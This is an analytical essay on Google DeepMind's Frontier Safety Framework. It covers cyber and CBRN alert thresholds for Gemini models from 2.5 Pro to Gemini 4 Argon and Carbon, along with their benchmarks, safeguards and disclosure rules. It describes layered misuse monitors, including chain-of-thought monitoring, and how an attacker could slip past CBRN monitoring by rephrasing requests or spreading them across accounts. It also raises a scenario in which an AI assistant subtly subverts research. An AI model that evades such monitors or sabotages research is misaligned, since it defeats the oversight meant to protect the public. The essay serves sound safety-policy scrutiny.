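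The argument is sound for a single release considered alone. Suppose the yearly chance of a severe attack is 1%, and one company's poorly protected model raises it to 3%. A second company then releases a model that is equally capable and poorly protected. Most attackers who would use it already have the first, so the chance rises only to 3.1%.

If both companies reason this way, each can find its own contribution acceptable while the total risk stays about three times as high as it was. The second can say that its model adds just 0.1 percentage points. The first can now say the same, because strengthening its own safeguards would send attackers to the second model and reduce the chance only from 3.1% to 3%. The risk falls towards 1% only if both act.

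A similar allowance applies to security, and it has become easier to use. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind said it might adjust a recommended security level if a model was no more capable than widely available models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. Since version 3.0, its example has been a model with capabilities similar to those of publicly available models with weaker security, whether or not those models have demonstrably contributed to severe risks. Protecting Google's weights would achieve less in that case because thieves could get similar capabilities elsewhere.

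In version 2.0, Google DeepMind included a broader escape clause, saying that its adoption of the Framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Version 3.0 omits this clause, but the company still maintains that some safeguards protect society only if the whole industry applies them. It makes this point most strongly about Security Level 4, which it says the frontier AI field must take on as a whole.

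The allowance weakens the link between the early warning and the response. An alert is based on Google's model, but the safeguards that follow may depend on how weak another company's safeguards are. If that company later improves its protections or withdraws its model, Google's justification weakens even though its own model has not changed. Google may update its assessments after release, but it does not list a change in rival models as a reason to do so.

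### Who learns of an alert

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind was only exploring internal policies for alerting "relevant stakeholder bodies" when a model reached the evaluation thresholds. In some cases it might also have told them about its mitigation plans and how well the mitigations had worked. Notice at this stage would have reached outsiders while they still had time to prepare.

Version 2.0 moved the trigger for disclosure to the CCL, and later versions have kept it there. Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind aims to inform government authorities if a model has reached a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", provided that sharing the information would help make frontier AI safer. The company may then describe the model, the test results and its mitigation plans, subject to confidentiality.

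These conditions exclude most of the situations in which a warning would be useful. An alert alone does not meet them, and neither does a model that has reached a CCL if the company judges that its safeguards have dealt with the risk. A government would therefore have no chance to question that judgement under this provision. The clearest case for disclosure is a dangerous model that the company cannot yet safeguard, and even then the company only "aims" to share the information.

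Publicizing alerts has drawbacks, because many will be false alarms and detailed results could show attackers which capabilities are worth seeking. A confidential notice to a few agencies would reduce the risk of helping attackers. It could also give defenders more time to prepare, since hospitals and power companies may need longer to fix their systems than Google needs to add a filter to its model.

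Google has shared more than the Framework requires. In its published report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company named the alerts its models had reached, and it took part in the US government's voluntary access process with Gemini 4 Argon, as The Indian Express reported. The legal reporting duties in the European Union and California apply separately. But such reports usually come out with the model or after it, and the voluntary process depends on the company continuing to take part. The Framework does not give any outside body the right to be told about an alert before the model that caused it is on the market.

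## Cyber alerts from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4

Cyber risk has produced the longest run of alerts under the Framework. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1 in spring 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it later. Google DeepMind concluded that each of these models was still below the CCL, but it was less sure about Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026.

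### A benchmark that stands in for the cost of an attack

The alerts are based mainly on the key skills benchmark, which the company developed with an outside firm. It consists of 50 challenges in reconnaissance, tool development, tool use and staying hidden. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) places the easy challenges at the level of a college student, the medium ones at the level of a graduate student, and the 12 hard ones at the level of an experienced security professional.

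A single success in 10 to 200 attempts counts as solving a challenge. Cybersecurity experts then review the results and judge whether the model has reached the CCL.

Google DeepMind uses the benchmark results to estimate how much money a model would save attackers on average. Major attacks take skilled labour. If a model can do work that an attacker would otherwise have to hire a professional to do, attacks become cheaper and more people can afford them. The company studied past attacks and estimated the labour cost of each phase, then worked out which skills the attacks required and matched the benchmark's challenges to them.

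The estimate is rough because each challenge tests a single task, while a real attacker has to connect many. The count of solved challenges also leaves out the computing power the model's attempts use, which can cancel much of the saving.

### The first alert

The first model to reach the threshold was the experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro dated 25 March 2025. It solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. These add up to 48 challenges, two fewer than the full benchmark. Google judged the model to be below the CCL because it failed most of the hard challenges, which the company called "representative of real-world scenarios". But it thought revisions "in the next few months" might reach the CCL. In response, it planned to test more often and speed up its work on mitigations, which it did not specify.

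Google released a new version six weeks later, dated 6 May, and repeated some of the cyber tests on it. The new version solved one fewer easy challenge, two more medium ones and the same four of the 12 hard ones, so it was about as capable as the old one. Google relied on the earlier results for CBRN risk and AI research, where the March version had set off no alert. This is how a safety buffer should work, because a model below the alert threshold gives some assurance about its successor, but the successor to a model above the threshold needs its own tests.

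In later reports, the company gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's score as six hard challenges instead of four. A later version of the model or better elicitation could explain the difference. Outsiders can infer more about the threshold from the lower figure, though. If the threshold was a number of hard challenges, it was no higher than four in spring 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro later exceeded it by at least seven.

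Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which spends more computing power on each answer, was the second model to reach the threshold. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August, a little over four months after the first alert.

### Eleven of 12, and none of 13

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in November 2025, so Google could no longer argue, as it had in May, that its model failed most of the tasks representative of real attacks.

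Google DeepMind had expected this and prepared a second set of 13 harder challenges with the same outside firm. Each simulates a complete attack, and together they cover seven typical attack patterns. In preliminary results, Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 from start to finish, which the company took as confirmation that the model was below the CCL. Outside testers found that the model was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but still had difficulty with hard ones. The company's security team considered this consistent with its results.

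A harder test was necessary at this point because once a model passes the alert threshold, a company needs to know whether that model is dangerous, which takes tasks about as hard as the cyberattacks that would make it so. Fairly easy tasks are enough below the threshold, where the company mainly needs to know whether the next model could be dangerous.

However, the zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the CCL is about uplift and a human attacker can take over at the stage where the model fails. Suppose an attack has four stages, which account for 40%, 30%, 25% and 5% of its cost. A model that automates the first three but always fails at the last scores zero on an end-to-end test. Yet a person who does the last stage by hand can carry out the attack for 5% of the original cost, excluding the cost of running the model.

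The experts who reviewed Gemini 3 Pro may have considered partial progress, but the published figure excludes it, so readers cannot tell whether the model usually failed at the first stage or the last.

### What a full score and a zero can still tell

If a model solves 11 of the 12 hard challenges, its successor can improve by only one, however much more capable it is. The old set is still useful for testing weak models, because a small model that solves only two of the hard challenges is probably well below the CCL, and running the set takes fewer resources than simulating 13 complete attacks.

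Testers could also learn more from the old challenges by reporting how often a model succeeds. A model that solves a challenge once in 75 attempts gets the same credit as one that solves it 70 times, though the second is much more useful to an attacker who will be noticed after a few failures. Success rates would keep rising for some time after the number of solved challenges had reached 12.

The new set has the opposite problem, because a score of zero does not show how far the model is from completing an attack. The score could also rise suddenly. In the following invented example, every attack has four stages, the model has the same chance of completing each stage, and it tries each of the 13 attacks 75 times.

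| Chance of completing one stage | Chance of completing all four in one attempt | Expected number of attacks completed, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| 20% | 0.16% | 1.5 |
| 30% | 0.81% | 5.9 |
| 40% | 2.56% | 11.1 |

A model with a 10% chance of completing each stage would almost certainly complete no attacks, while its successor, with a 40% chance, would be expected to complete 11. Real stages differ in difficulty, so the rise would probably be less steep, but an end-to-end score is still a poor early warning on its own. The number of stages completed would rise sooner. Google DeepMind could set a second alert threshold on that number, but it did not specify in its Gemini 3 Pro report what result on the new challenges would count as an alert.

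### A new definition between two alerts

Google DeepMind changed its definition of Cyber Uplift Level 1 between the alerts for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro, replacing the tenfold cost reduction with added expected harm "at severe scale".

Neither definition is stricter in every case. Suppose a model cuts the cost of one kind of attack from $10 million to $1 million, but only a few governments have any reason to carry it out, and they could already afford it. The model meets the old definition but may add little harm. Suppose another model cuts the cost of a different attack from $500,000 to $200,000, which brings it within reach of many criminal groups, and attacks rise from five a year to 20. The 2.5-fold reduction is well short of what the old definition requires, but the added harm could be severe.

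Google DeepMind built the key skills benchmark around cost, so under the new definition it also has to estimate how many more attacks a given saving would lead to and how much damage they would do. The May and November 2025 findings were both "CCL not reached", but they used different definitions of the CCL. The number of challenges solved cannot be converted into a cost reduction, so outsiders cannot tell whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the old threshold of a tenfold reduction.

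In May 2025, Google also tested for a second cyber CCL, Cyber Autonomy Level 1, which a model reaches if it drastically reduces the cost of complete attacks on organisations with limited security. In November, it assessed Gemini 3 Pro only for uplift. A model that made it cheap to attack thousands of small clinics and town councils would clearly have been a concern under the autonomy level. Under the present wording, Google has to judge whether such attacks count as high-impact and whether their combined harm is severe.

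### Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Flash models

Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in February 2026. Google DeepMind found that it was more capable at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro and again exceeded the alert threshold, but remained below the CCL. Because earlier models had set off the alert, the company did extra cyber testing, with and without Deep Think mode. It published no cyber scores, so the size of the gain is unknown.

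Even with a lot of computing power, Deep Think did not appear more capable than the ordinary model, and it did considerably worse once the company counted the cost of running it. As a hypothetical example, if a model solves a task once in 50 attempts at $30 each, a success costs $1,500 on average. A slower mode that succeeds twice as often but costs $150 per attempt would cost $3,750 per success, so an attacker would be better off without it.

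Google released no larger successor for the next seven months. Most of the models it released in that time were from the cheaper Flash series, beginning with Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. When Gemini 3.6 Flash came out in July, the planned Gemini 3.5 Pro was still delayed and Gemini 4 was already in training, according to The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models*.

Google's July releases came with cyber precautions. Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.6 Flash had enhanced safeguards against CBRN and cyber misuse. In the model card, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, Google DeepMind acknowledged that it was still working on resistance to jailbreaks. Google restricted Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to governments and selected partners because of the potential risks. Ten weeks later, it used a similar approach for a much stronger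 model.

On 26 August, Google DeepMind (2026) wrote in the model card for a group of audio models that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash were its most generally capable models. Neither had reached any TCL or CCL. Google introduced Argon five weeks later.

### Whether Argon is near the CCL or at it

Google reported that Argon was a significant step up in its frontier safety domains. In the passage Zvi quotes from the safety report's executive summary, the company said it could not rule out that Argon, without its safeguards, was "approaching" Cyber Uplift Level 1. Taken literally, this means only that Argon may have been near the CCL, not that it may have reached it.

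Other descriptions are stronger. Zvi summarises the separate model card as unable to rule out various thresholds, without mentioning "approaching", and describes the main finding as capabilities "potentially crossing key thresholds". He also calls the layout of the report's threshold table "very sloppy and confusing", so the answer was not obvious even to someone who had worked through the full document.

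The literal reading also makes the finding oddly weak. Gemini 2.5 Pro and three later models had already passed a threshold meant to detect models approaching the CCL, so if Argon was also only approaching it, Google had nothing new to report in this domain. Yet Google presented the result as a change and added mitigations in response. More likely, Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the CCL, which would fit its established designation, "cannot rule out being at the CCL". The summary does not state this, however, and it does not state that Argon reached the CCL.

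The distinction affects what Google owes under its own rules, which require a safety case only for a model that has reached a CCL.

According to Hindustan Times, Argon scored 68% on CWE-bench v1, a public benchmark of how well models repair security flaws, and tied for first place with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67%. Repairing flaws is defensive work, so the benchmark does not measure how much a model would help an attacker. At most, the tie suggests that Argon was not far ahead of models other companies already offered, which Google may take into account when it assesses the remaining risk.

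### Argon's safeguards and its staged release

Zvi lists the layers of safeguards that the report describes for Argon. Google filters the training data and trains the model to behave safely. While the model is in use, Google runs classifiers to check for harmful material, probes to examine the model's internal activity, and monitors to read its chain of thought, along with simpler pattern-matching rules. After release, Google looks for signs of deliberate misuse and acts against the accounts involved.

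Several layers are harder to defeat than one, provided they do not all fail on the same input. Zvi would have liked more detail and notes that Google keeps the descriptions vague to protect trade secrets. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a precise description of a filter would help people get around it, but outsiders must then rely on Google's own tests of how well the layers work.

The other main safeguard was staged access, starting with the trusted cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind programme. The Indian Express reported that paying developers and subscribers to Google's Ultra plan would come next, followed by a wider release. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers Fairwind in its chapter on mitigations, so the company counts restricted access as a safeguard.

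These defenders and Google's internal teams got the model without cyber guardrails because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. A program's maintainer has to find its flaws before repairing them, so a filter that stops a criminal from finding them will also stop the maintainer. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the model had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide, which Google said other frontier models had missed. An attacker with the same ability would have exposed patients' data.

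Google also used the delay to work on its defences. Before the wider release, it wanted to strengthen its protections against misuse and prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads), its monitoring for misalignment, and the isolated environments in which the model runs.

The wider release came about two weeks after the first. Defenders can find and fix some flaws in that time, but a fix doesn't protect a system until it is installed. A hospital that takes six weeks to update its software would still be exposed for about a month after the public gets the model. During that month, its security would depend on the public version's guardrails and on attackers not having an equally good model from another source.

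### Gemini 4 Carbon

Google's next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, also went first to a small group of defenders. It is stronger than Argon at security work. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) gives its results in three outside evaluations, all without guardrails:

| Test | What it measures | Carbon's score |
|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | Finding vulnerabilities in real software | 88.2% |
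| ExploitGym | Determining whether a vulnerability is exploitable | 54.8% |
| CWE-bench | Repairing security flaws | 71.0% |

Mediasat's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, its most powerful AI model* (2026) reported that Carbon beat rival models at all three stages. In Google's internal tests, Carbon also wrote secure code more than twice as often as Argon.

The first two tests are more relevant to the CCL than the third, because an attacker also has to find flaws and know which ones are usable. They still cover only part of an attack, and neither score can be converted into an estimate of added harm. But if Google could not rule out that Argon was near the CCL, it has even less reason to rule this out for a model that is better at finding flaws and judging whether attackers could use them. Carbon's safeguards build on Argon's, with the same combination of training, real-time misuse defences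 and monitoring of the model's reasoning. This is sensible if Argon's safeguards were stronger than Argon needed, because a more capable model does more damage when its safeguards fail.

### Eighteen months from the first alert to Argon

The first alert came from the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro dated 25 March 2025, just over 18 months before Argon reached its first outside users on 30 September 2026. The alert was public in the model card by 9 May 2025. Counted from that date, the lead time was almost 17 months.

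| Date | Event | Time since the first alert |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, the first model above the alert threshold | None |
| 1 August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, also above it | 4 months |
| 22 September 2025 | New definition of the cyber CCL | 6 months |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro solves 11 of 12 hard challenges; harder test in use | 8 months |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, stronger but below the CCL | 11 months |
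| July 2026 | Enhanced safeguards on Gemini 3.6 Flash; restricted release of 3.5 Flash Cyber | 16 months |
| 26 August 2026 | Google reports its most capable models below every TCL and CCL | 17 months |
| 30 September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon goes to trusted defenders | 18 months |

This was much longer than the "next few months" that Google had considered possible, and longer than the 2024 buffer required. Epoch AI estimates that training compute alone grows fivefold a year. At that rate, it grows about 11-fold in 18 months, nearly twice the sixfold increase in version 1.0.

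All four alerts before Argon were false alarms by the strict definition, because the next published assessment after each one found that no model had reached the CCL. They were still useful, because a company needs many months to hire an insider-risk team, build misuse classifiers and recruit trusted partners, and an alert that was correct in the strict sense might have left it only a few weeks.

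The 18-month lead looks better than it was, partly because the company redefined the CCL a third of the way through, so the start and end points refer to different danger levels. The delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro may also have lengthened the lead. If that model had appeared in early summer with much of Argon's ability, the lead would have been about 15 months.

How well Google used the time is harder to judge. The second benchmark was ready within eight months, and the extra tests on later models show that the alert changed the company's routine. The first safeguards described publicly as enhanced came with Gemini 3.6 Flash, 16 months after the alert and ten weeks before Argon. But Google said in May 2025 that it was accelerating its mitigations, and it reported that November that those on Gemini 3 Pro substantially reduced the risk. The improvements before Gemini 3.6 Flash may therefore have been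 considerable, but few details are public.

The alert also did not show how close Google's models were to a danger level. It had been on since March 2025, whether models solved four hard challenges or 11, so by the summer of 2026 another alert told the company almost nothing new. In late August, Google's most capable models were below every danger level, but five weeks later it released a model that may have reached at least one. A second alert threshold, based on how many stages of the 13 simulated attacks a model could complete, might have shown the company how close its models were.

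## Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear alerts

The cyber alert remained in place across successive Gemini models, but the alert for CBRN Uplift Level 1 lasted less than four months. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold in August 2025, and Google could not at first rule out that the model had also reached the CCL. Google DeepMind later redefined the CCL. By November, the company had concluded that Deep Think was below the CCL and that its newest model, Gemini 3 Pro, was below the alert threshold.

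### An alert without a lead

Google gave Deep Think a full round of tests because the model differed so much from the Gemini 2.5 Pro versions it had already tested. In the model card of 1 August 2025, Google judged that Deep Think had enough technical knowledge "in certain CBRN scenarios and stages" to reach the alert threshold. Google needed further study to decide whether the model had also reached the CCL.

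The safety buffer is supposed to separate the alert threshold from the danger level, but Google had to consider both on the same day. The March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had not triggered a CBRN alert, and a little over four months later Google had a model that might already be at the danger level.

Better testing may explain part of the jump. For Deep Think, Google added in-depth red-teaming by eight internal and seven external experts. They worked through selected attack scenarios, then estimated how much the model would increase a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, but estimated that the model helped substantially more than web searches in some parts of the process. Google named this exercise and the model's general capabilities as the main reasons for the alert. If the same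 experts had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring, the alert might have come earlier.

The other evidence was more mixed. Deep Think scored higher than any earlier Gemini model on three outside sets of multiple-choice questions. Experts found its answers to open-ended questions often more detailed than before and sometimes more accurate, but the model did not consistently help with every critical step. In interim results, outside testers reported better planning but also errors that only an expert would notice. These errors matter because the CCL was about attackers with few resources, who are unlikely to have an expert to catch them.

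### Safeguards for an undecided case

The Framework does not specify what Google must do when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL, but Google set a demanding precedent with Deep Think by treating it in some respects as if it had. Google wrote a safety case, which its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed before launch. The company's security already matched RAND's second level, which version 2.0 of the Framework recommended for this CCL.

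Its safeguards included measures to block dangerous answers, limits on how much each person could use the model, and a two-stage monitoring system. An automated process flagged possible misuse, then human reviewers, including CBRN specialists, examined what it flagged and could have accounts disabled. Because this review took place after the conversation, it could be slower and more thorough than a live filter, but it could not stop the first dangerous answer.

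Google argued that building a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon takes a long time and many exchanges with the model, which gives the company many chances to notice. Suppose the monitoring catches 2% of dangerous conversations and an attacker needs 100 of them. The chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. But this assumes that the chance of catching each conversation is independent of the others. An attacker who finds a way to phrase requests that the monitoring misses could complete all 100 conversations undetected, and one who uses several accounts could make the pattern harder to see.

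### The finding Google reversed

In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind wrote that "subsequent analysis" had confirmed that Deep Think did not meet the CCL. It gave no details and did not say whether it used the old definition or the new one. Google DeepMind still dates the Deep Think model card to 1 August 2025 in its list of cards, so anyone who reads only that card will think the question is open.

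The conclusion is plausible, because outside groups that regularly tested Gemini models had found that the models could give high-level strategies but not the consistent, verified detail an attacker with few resources would need. Still, outsiders have no way to judge the correction, because Google DeepMind published the alarming finding in one document and withdrew it in a single sentence of another.

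### From assistance to expected harm

The two definitions differ in whom the model helps and in what the help has to lead to.

| | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | An actor with few resources | Actors with low to medium resources |
| What the model provides | Significant assistance with dual-use scientific protocols | Uplift in reference scenarios |
| What must result | A substantial increase in the ability to cause a mass casualty event | Additional expected harm at severe scale |

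Dual-use protocols are laboratory procedures useful for both legitimate research and weapons work. Reference scenarios are the attack scenarios Google DeepMind selects through threat modelling. Expected harm depends on how many people attempt an attack, how much the model raises their chance of success, and how much damage a successful attack does.

In a hypothetical example, ten groups with few resources each attempt an attack that would kill 1,000 people. A model raises each group's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.1%. This tenfold increase in ability would probably count as substantial under version 2.0, but it adds only nine expected deaths (10 × 0.0009 × 1,000). Another model raises the chance for ten better-equipped groups from 10% to 12%. This adds 200 expected deaths, but the old definition would not cover it because these groups have more resources and their ability has grown by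 only a fifth. The new definition can therefore be stricter than the old one in some cases and looser in others.

Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its CCLs to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance and mitigation. Two months later, in the Gemini 3 Pro report, it described the new version as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". As with the cyber CCL, the change ties the danger level more closely to harm but makes that level harder to test for. The company acknowledged in the same report that its harm estimates were "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data".

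### Higher scores but no alert

Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than earlier models on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, and notably better than Deep Think on one part of it. Its score on a virology troubleshooting test did not change significantly. If the alert had depended on these scores alone, switching it off would have been hard to justify.

Google DeepMind based its decision on what an attacker could do with the model's answers. Experts found that the answers to open-ended questions were generally accurate but contained little that was not already on the web, and lacked the detail that attackers with low to medium resources would need. The answers mainly saved time. Google had asked the experts who examined Deep Think about time savings as well as the chance of success, which helps explain the different outcome. Under the new definition, saving time matters only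 if it leads to more harm, and the company judged that it would not lead to more harm at severe scale.

Google DeepMind had also changed the red-teaming by dividing each scenario into stages and adding a short summary of what someone could find for each stage using only the internet. The written baseline makes it easier to recognise when a model is repeating public information, so experts may report less uplift even if the model is just as capable.

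Outside testers broadly agreed with the company. Those who tested chemical and biological risks found that Gemini 3 Pro could save time for technically trained users but gave others minimal help and sometimes hindered them. Those who tested radiological and nuclear risks rated its potential for misuse as moderate, the second-lowest of four grades, and judged its answers too incomplete to give significant uplift.

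The two alert results cannot be compared directly, because the model, the definition of the threshold and the testing method all changed between them. Google has published a result for Deep Think under the old threshold and one for Gemini 3 Pro under the new threshold, but not the other two combinations. Applying the new threshold to Deep Think would have shown whether the new definition explained the different results. This would have taken fairly little extra work, since the company already had most of the evidence.

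Google DeepMind set the old level, found that a model might have reached it, replaced the level, and then found the next model further from danger. Each step may have been correct, but only the company could check them all. This illustrates a broader criticism in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the Framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

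### What happened in a real laboratory

Written tests don't measure practical skill. Someone who knows every step of a procedure can still fail because of poor technique, so Google DeepMind also considered a randomised laboratory trial that the Frontier Model Forum coordinated and partly funded. Google DeepMind had only preliminary results from the trial when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the final results in February 2026, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. This is almost certainly the trial Google DeepMind described, because the funder, design and models match, although Google DeepMind had named Panoplia Laboratories as the organiser and most of these researchers work at Active Site in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

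The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that might have blocked participants' questions. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked on five tasks that together modelled a virology workflow. They had no instructor, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

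Four people with AI access (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks at the core of the workflow, a difference that was not statistically significant. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of significance. The AI group also finished cell culture about six days sooner, and had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

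A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Gains of this size could compound over a long procedure, but the researchers' estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.3, again with a wide range. Multiplying 1.4 across three tasks would give 2.7.

Too few people finished for the trial to settle the question. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result makes very large uplift for novices unlikely, but a smaller effect could still matter if many people tried.

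Novices are also only some of the actors covered by the new CCL, which extends to those with medium resources. Such actors may include trained people, and outside testers thought Gemini 3 Pro saved trained users time. The trial is therefore better evidence about the low-resourced actor in the old definition than about everyone in the new one.

The results were very different for computer-based work. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reported that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not using the models' full capabilities.

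A later analysis of the trial's transcripts by SecureBio and RAND, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, gives a reason to doubt that the need for practical skill will keep protecting the world as models improve. The models frequently gave incorrect advice, which was an obstacle in addition to the lack of hands-on skill. Newer models can remove this added obstacle by making fewer mistakes. The trial supported Google DeepMind's decision in November 2025, but it provides little evidence about a model released a year later, and Hong and colleagues caution against using it to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models.

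### Gemini 4 Argon and the tracked level

Google's position changed again with Gemini 4 Argon. In the executive summary that Zvi quotes, Google said it could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was "approaching" CBRN Uplift Level 1 for biological information. It described the danger as "informational uplift with severe harm potential". As with the cyber finding, it is unclear from the wording whether Argon might already have been at the CCL.

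The finding concerns biology, and the summary contains no similar warning about chemical, radiological or nuclear risks. It also concerns information, which the laboratory trial had shown to be only part of what an attacker needs. The definition of the CCL had stayed essentially the same since version 3.0, so comparing Argon's result with Gemini 3 Pro's is much more reliable than comparing Gemini 3 Pro's with Deep Think's. The comparison between Argon and Gemini 3 Pro indicates that the models had moved closer to the danger level in less than a year.

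Argon was also Google's first new flagship since version 3.1 introduced the CBRN TCL, which covers the same actors as the CCL but significant rather than severe harm. Google assessed the model against both levels, devoting about five pages of its report to the CCL and about one to the TCL. The only TCL mentioned in the executive summary is the one for stealth and situational awareness. Yet a model that may be approaching the CCL should normally have reached the TCL already, unless the two measure quite different things.

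The TCL matters most if Google regards Argon as still below the CCL, because a model that reaches only the TCL still needs a formal decision on its remaining risk before release. The framework lacked this requirement in 2025, when Google was unsure whether Deep Think had reached the CCL and had to decide for itself how to treat the model.

Google tested how well Argon's safeguards covered CBRN misuse, and separately how well they resisted jailbreaks aimed at chemical and biological harm. The two-week head start for cyber defenders kept the number of users small, but it was less useful against CBRN misuse than against cyber misuse because defenders can use that time to repair software, and there is no equivalent repair for a biological threat.

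Later models came with assurances about safeguards but no new capability findings. Help Net Security's account of Gemini 4 Carbon mentions the protections carried over from Argon but gives no CBRN result. Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* gives none either, but reports Google's promise that Neon, which replaced Argon, would keep Carbon's level of protection against severe misuse.

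### Whether the 2025 alert was a warning for 2026

| Date of finding | Model | Version of the Framework | CBRN result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 | No alert |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 2.0 | Alert; CCL at first not ruled out, later judged not reached |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0 | No alert |
| August 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash | 3.1 | Below the TCL and the CCL |
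| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 3.1 | Possibly approaching the CCL for biological information |

Deep Think's alert came 14 months before Argon reached its first outside users. As a prediction, it was a false alarm because Google DeepMind found Gemini 3 Pro below the CCL at the next major assessment, although that assessment used a different CCL. Like the cyber alert, this one could not show how close later models were to the danger level.

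The alert worked better as a reason to prepare. The Deep Think alert led Google to build and test a full set of CBRN safeguards on a real product, and the company kept mitigations in place for Gemini 3 Pro although that model triggered no alert. It strengthened its CBRN protections again with Gemini 3.6 Flash. If Google had relied on the November result alone, it could have relaxed its filters, which also hinder legitimate biologists, and then had to rebuild them in a hurry.

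The benefit was smaller for security. RAND Security Level 2 was enough for Deep Think in 2025, but in April 2026 Google DeepMind raised its recommendation for this CCL to Security Level 2+. Google then had five and a half months before Argon's first release to add any protection it still lacked.

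## AI research, manipulation and loss of control

The cyber and CBRN alerts depend on how much a model could help an attacker. For AI research and loss of control, the most important users may be Google's own staff, and the danger may come from the model itself. Harmful manipulation is a misuse risk, like cyber and CBRN, but the company can measure it properly only through experiments on people.

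### Two danger levels for AI research

A model reaches the automation CCL when it can do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI capabilities", at about the same total cost. Google DeepMind does not say whether "any" means at least one team or every team. Under the first reading, a model reaches the level once it can replace the team with the most routine work. Under the second, it must also be able to replace the most inventive team, which could happen much later. An alert threshold that is early enough for the second reading could therefore be too late for the first.

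A model reaches the acceleration CCL once it "has been used to accelerate AI development", with the result that AI progress becomes substantially faster than its historical rate. The company therefore cannot establish that a model is at this level until the speed-up has happened. Suppose a laboratory's models normally gain 10 points a year on some index, the index can be off by five points, and a new model doubles the pace. The extra gain takes six months to reach five points, the size of the possible error. By then the laboratory has made a normal year's progress and may already have a successor to the model that caused the speed-up.

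A model reaches the CCL only if using it for AI development speeds up progress. Faster gains for other reasons, such as those that came with reasoning models, would not be enough by themselves. The company must therefore estimate how fast it would have advanced without the model.

Google DeepMind expects acceleration and automation to appear together but tracks them separately, since either alone could raise some of the risks. In one scenario, an untrustworthy AI assistant subtly subverts the research it helps with. In another, AI improves too fast for human oversight to keep up. The company has no historical data on such scenarios, so it set both CCLs by overall judgement rather than by calculating the harm. As a result, it can't work back to an alert threshold from a figure like the tenfold cost reduction in the old cyber CCL.

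### The company's own pace as an alarm

Under version 3.0, Google DeepMind could base the alert threshold for AI research on evidence of how much its models were speeding up its own work, instead of on test scores. Attackers may try harder than the testers did, but the company does not expect any other group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. If a model speeds up its own researchers only a little, the same will probably be true for others.

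This argument works well for a model that only Google has, but it is weaker after release, when rival laboratories can build the model into their own research. Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come more from systems of models integrated into workflows than from a model alone, so a rival with a better workflow could get a larger speed-up from the same model.

Internal evidence reflects the risk more directly than any benchmark, but the overall pace of research is a late signal. The share of the work that models can do unaided should change sooner. The table shows how that share relates to the pace of research if a project's steps happen one after another and automated steps take no time.

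| Share of the work automated | Speed of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1x |
| 30% | 1.4x |
| 60% | 2.5x |
| 80% | 5x |
| 90% | 10x |

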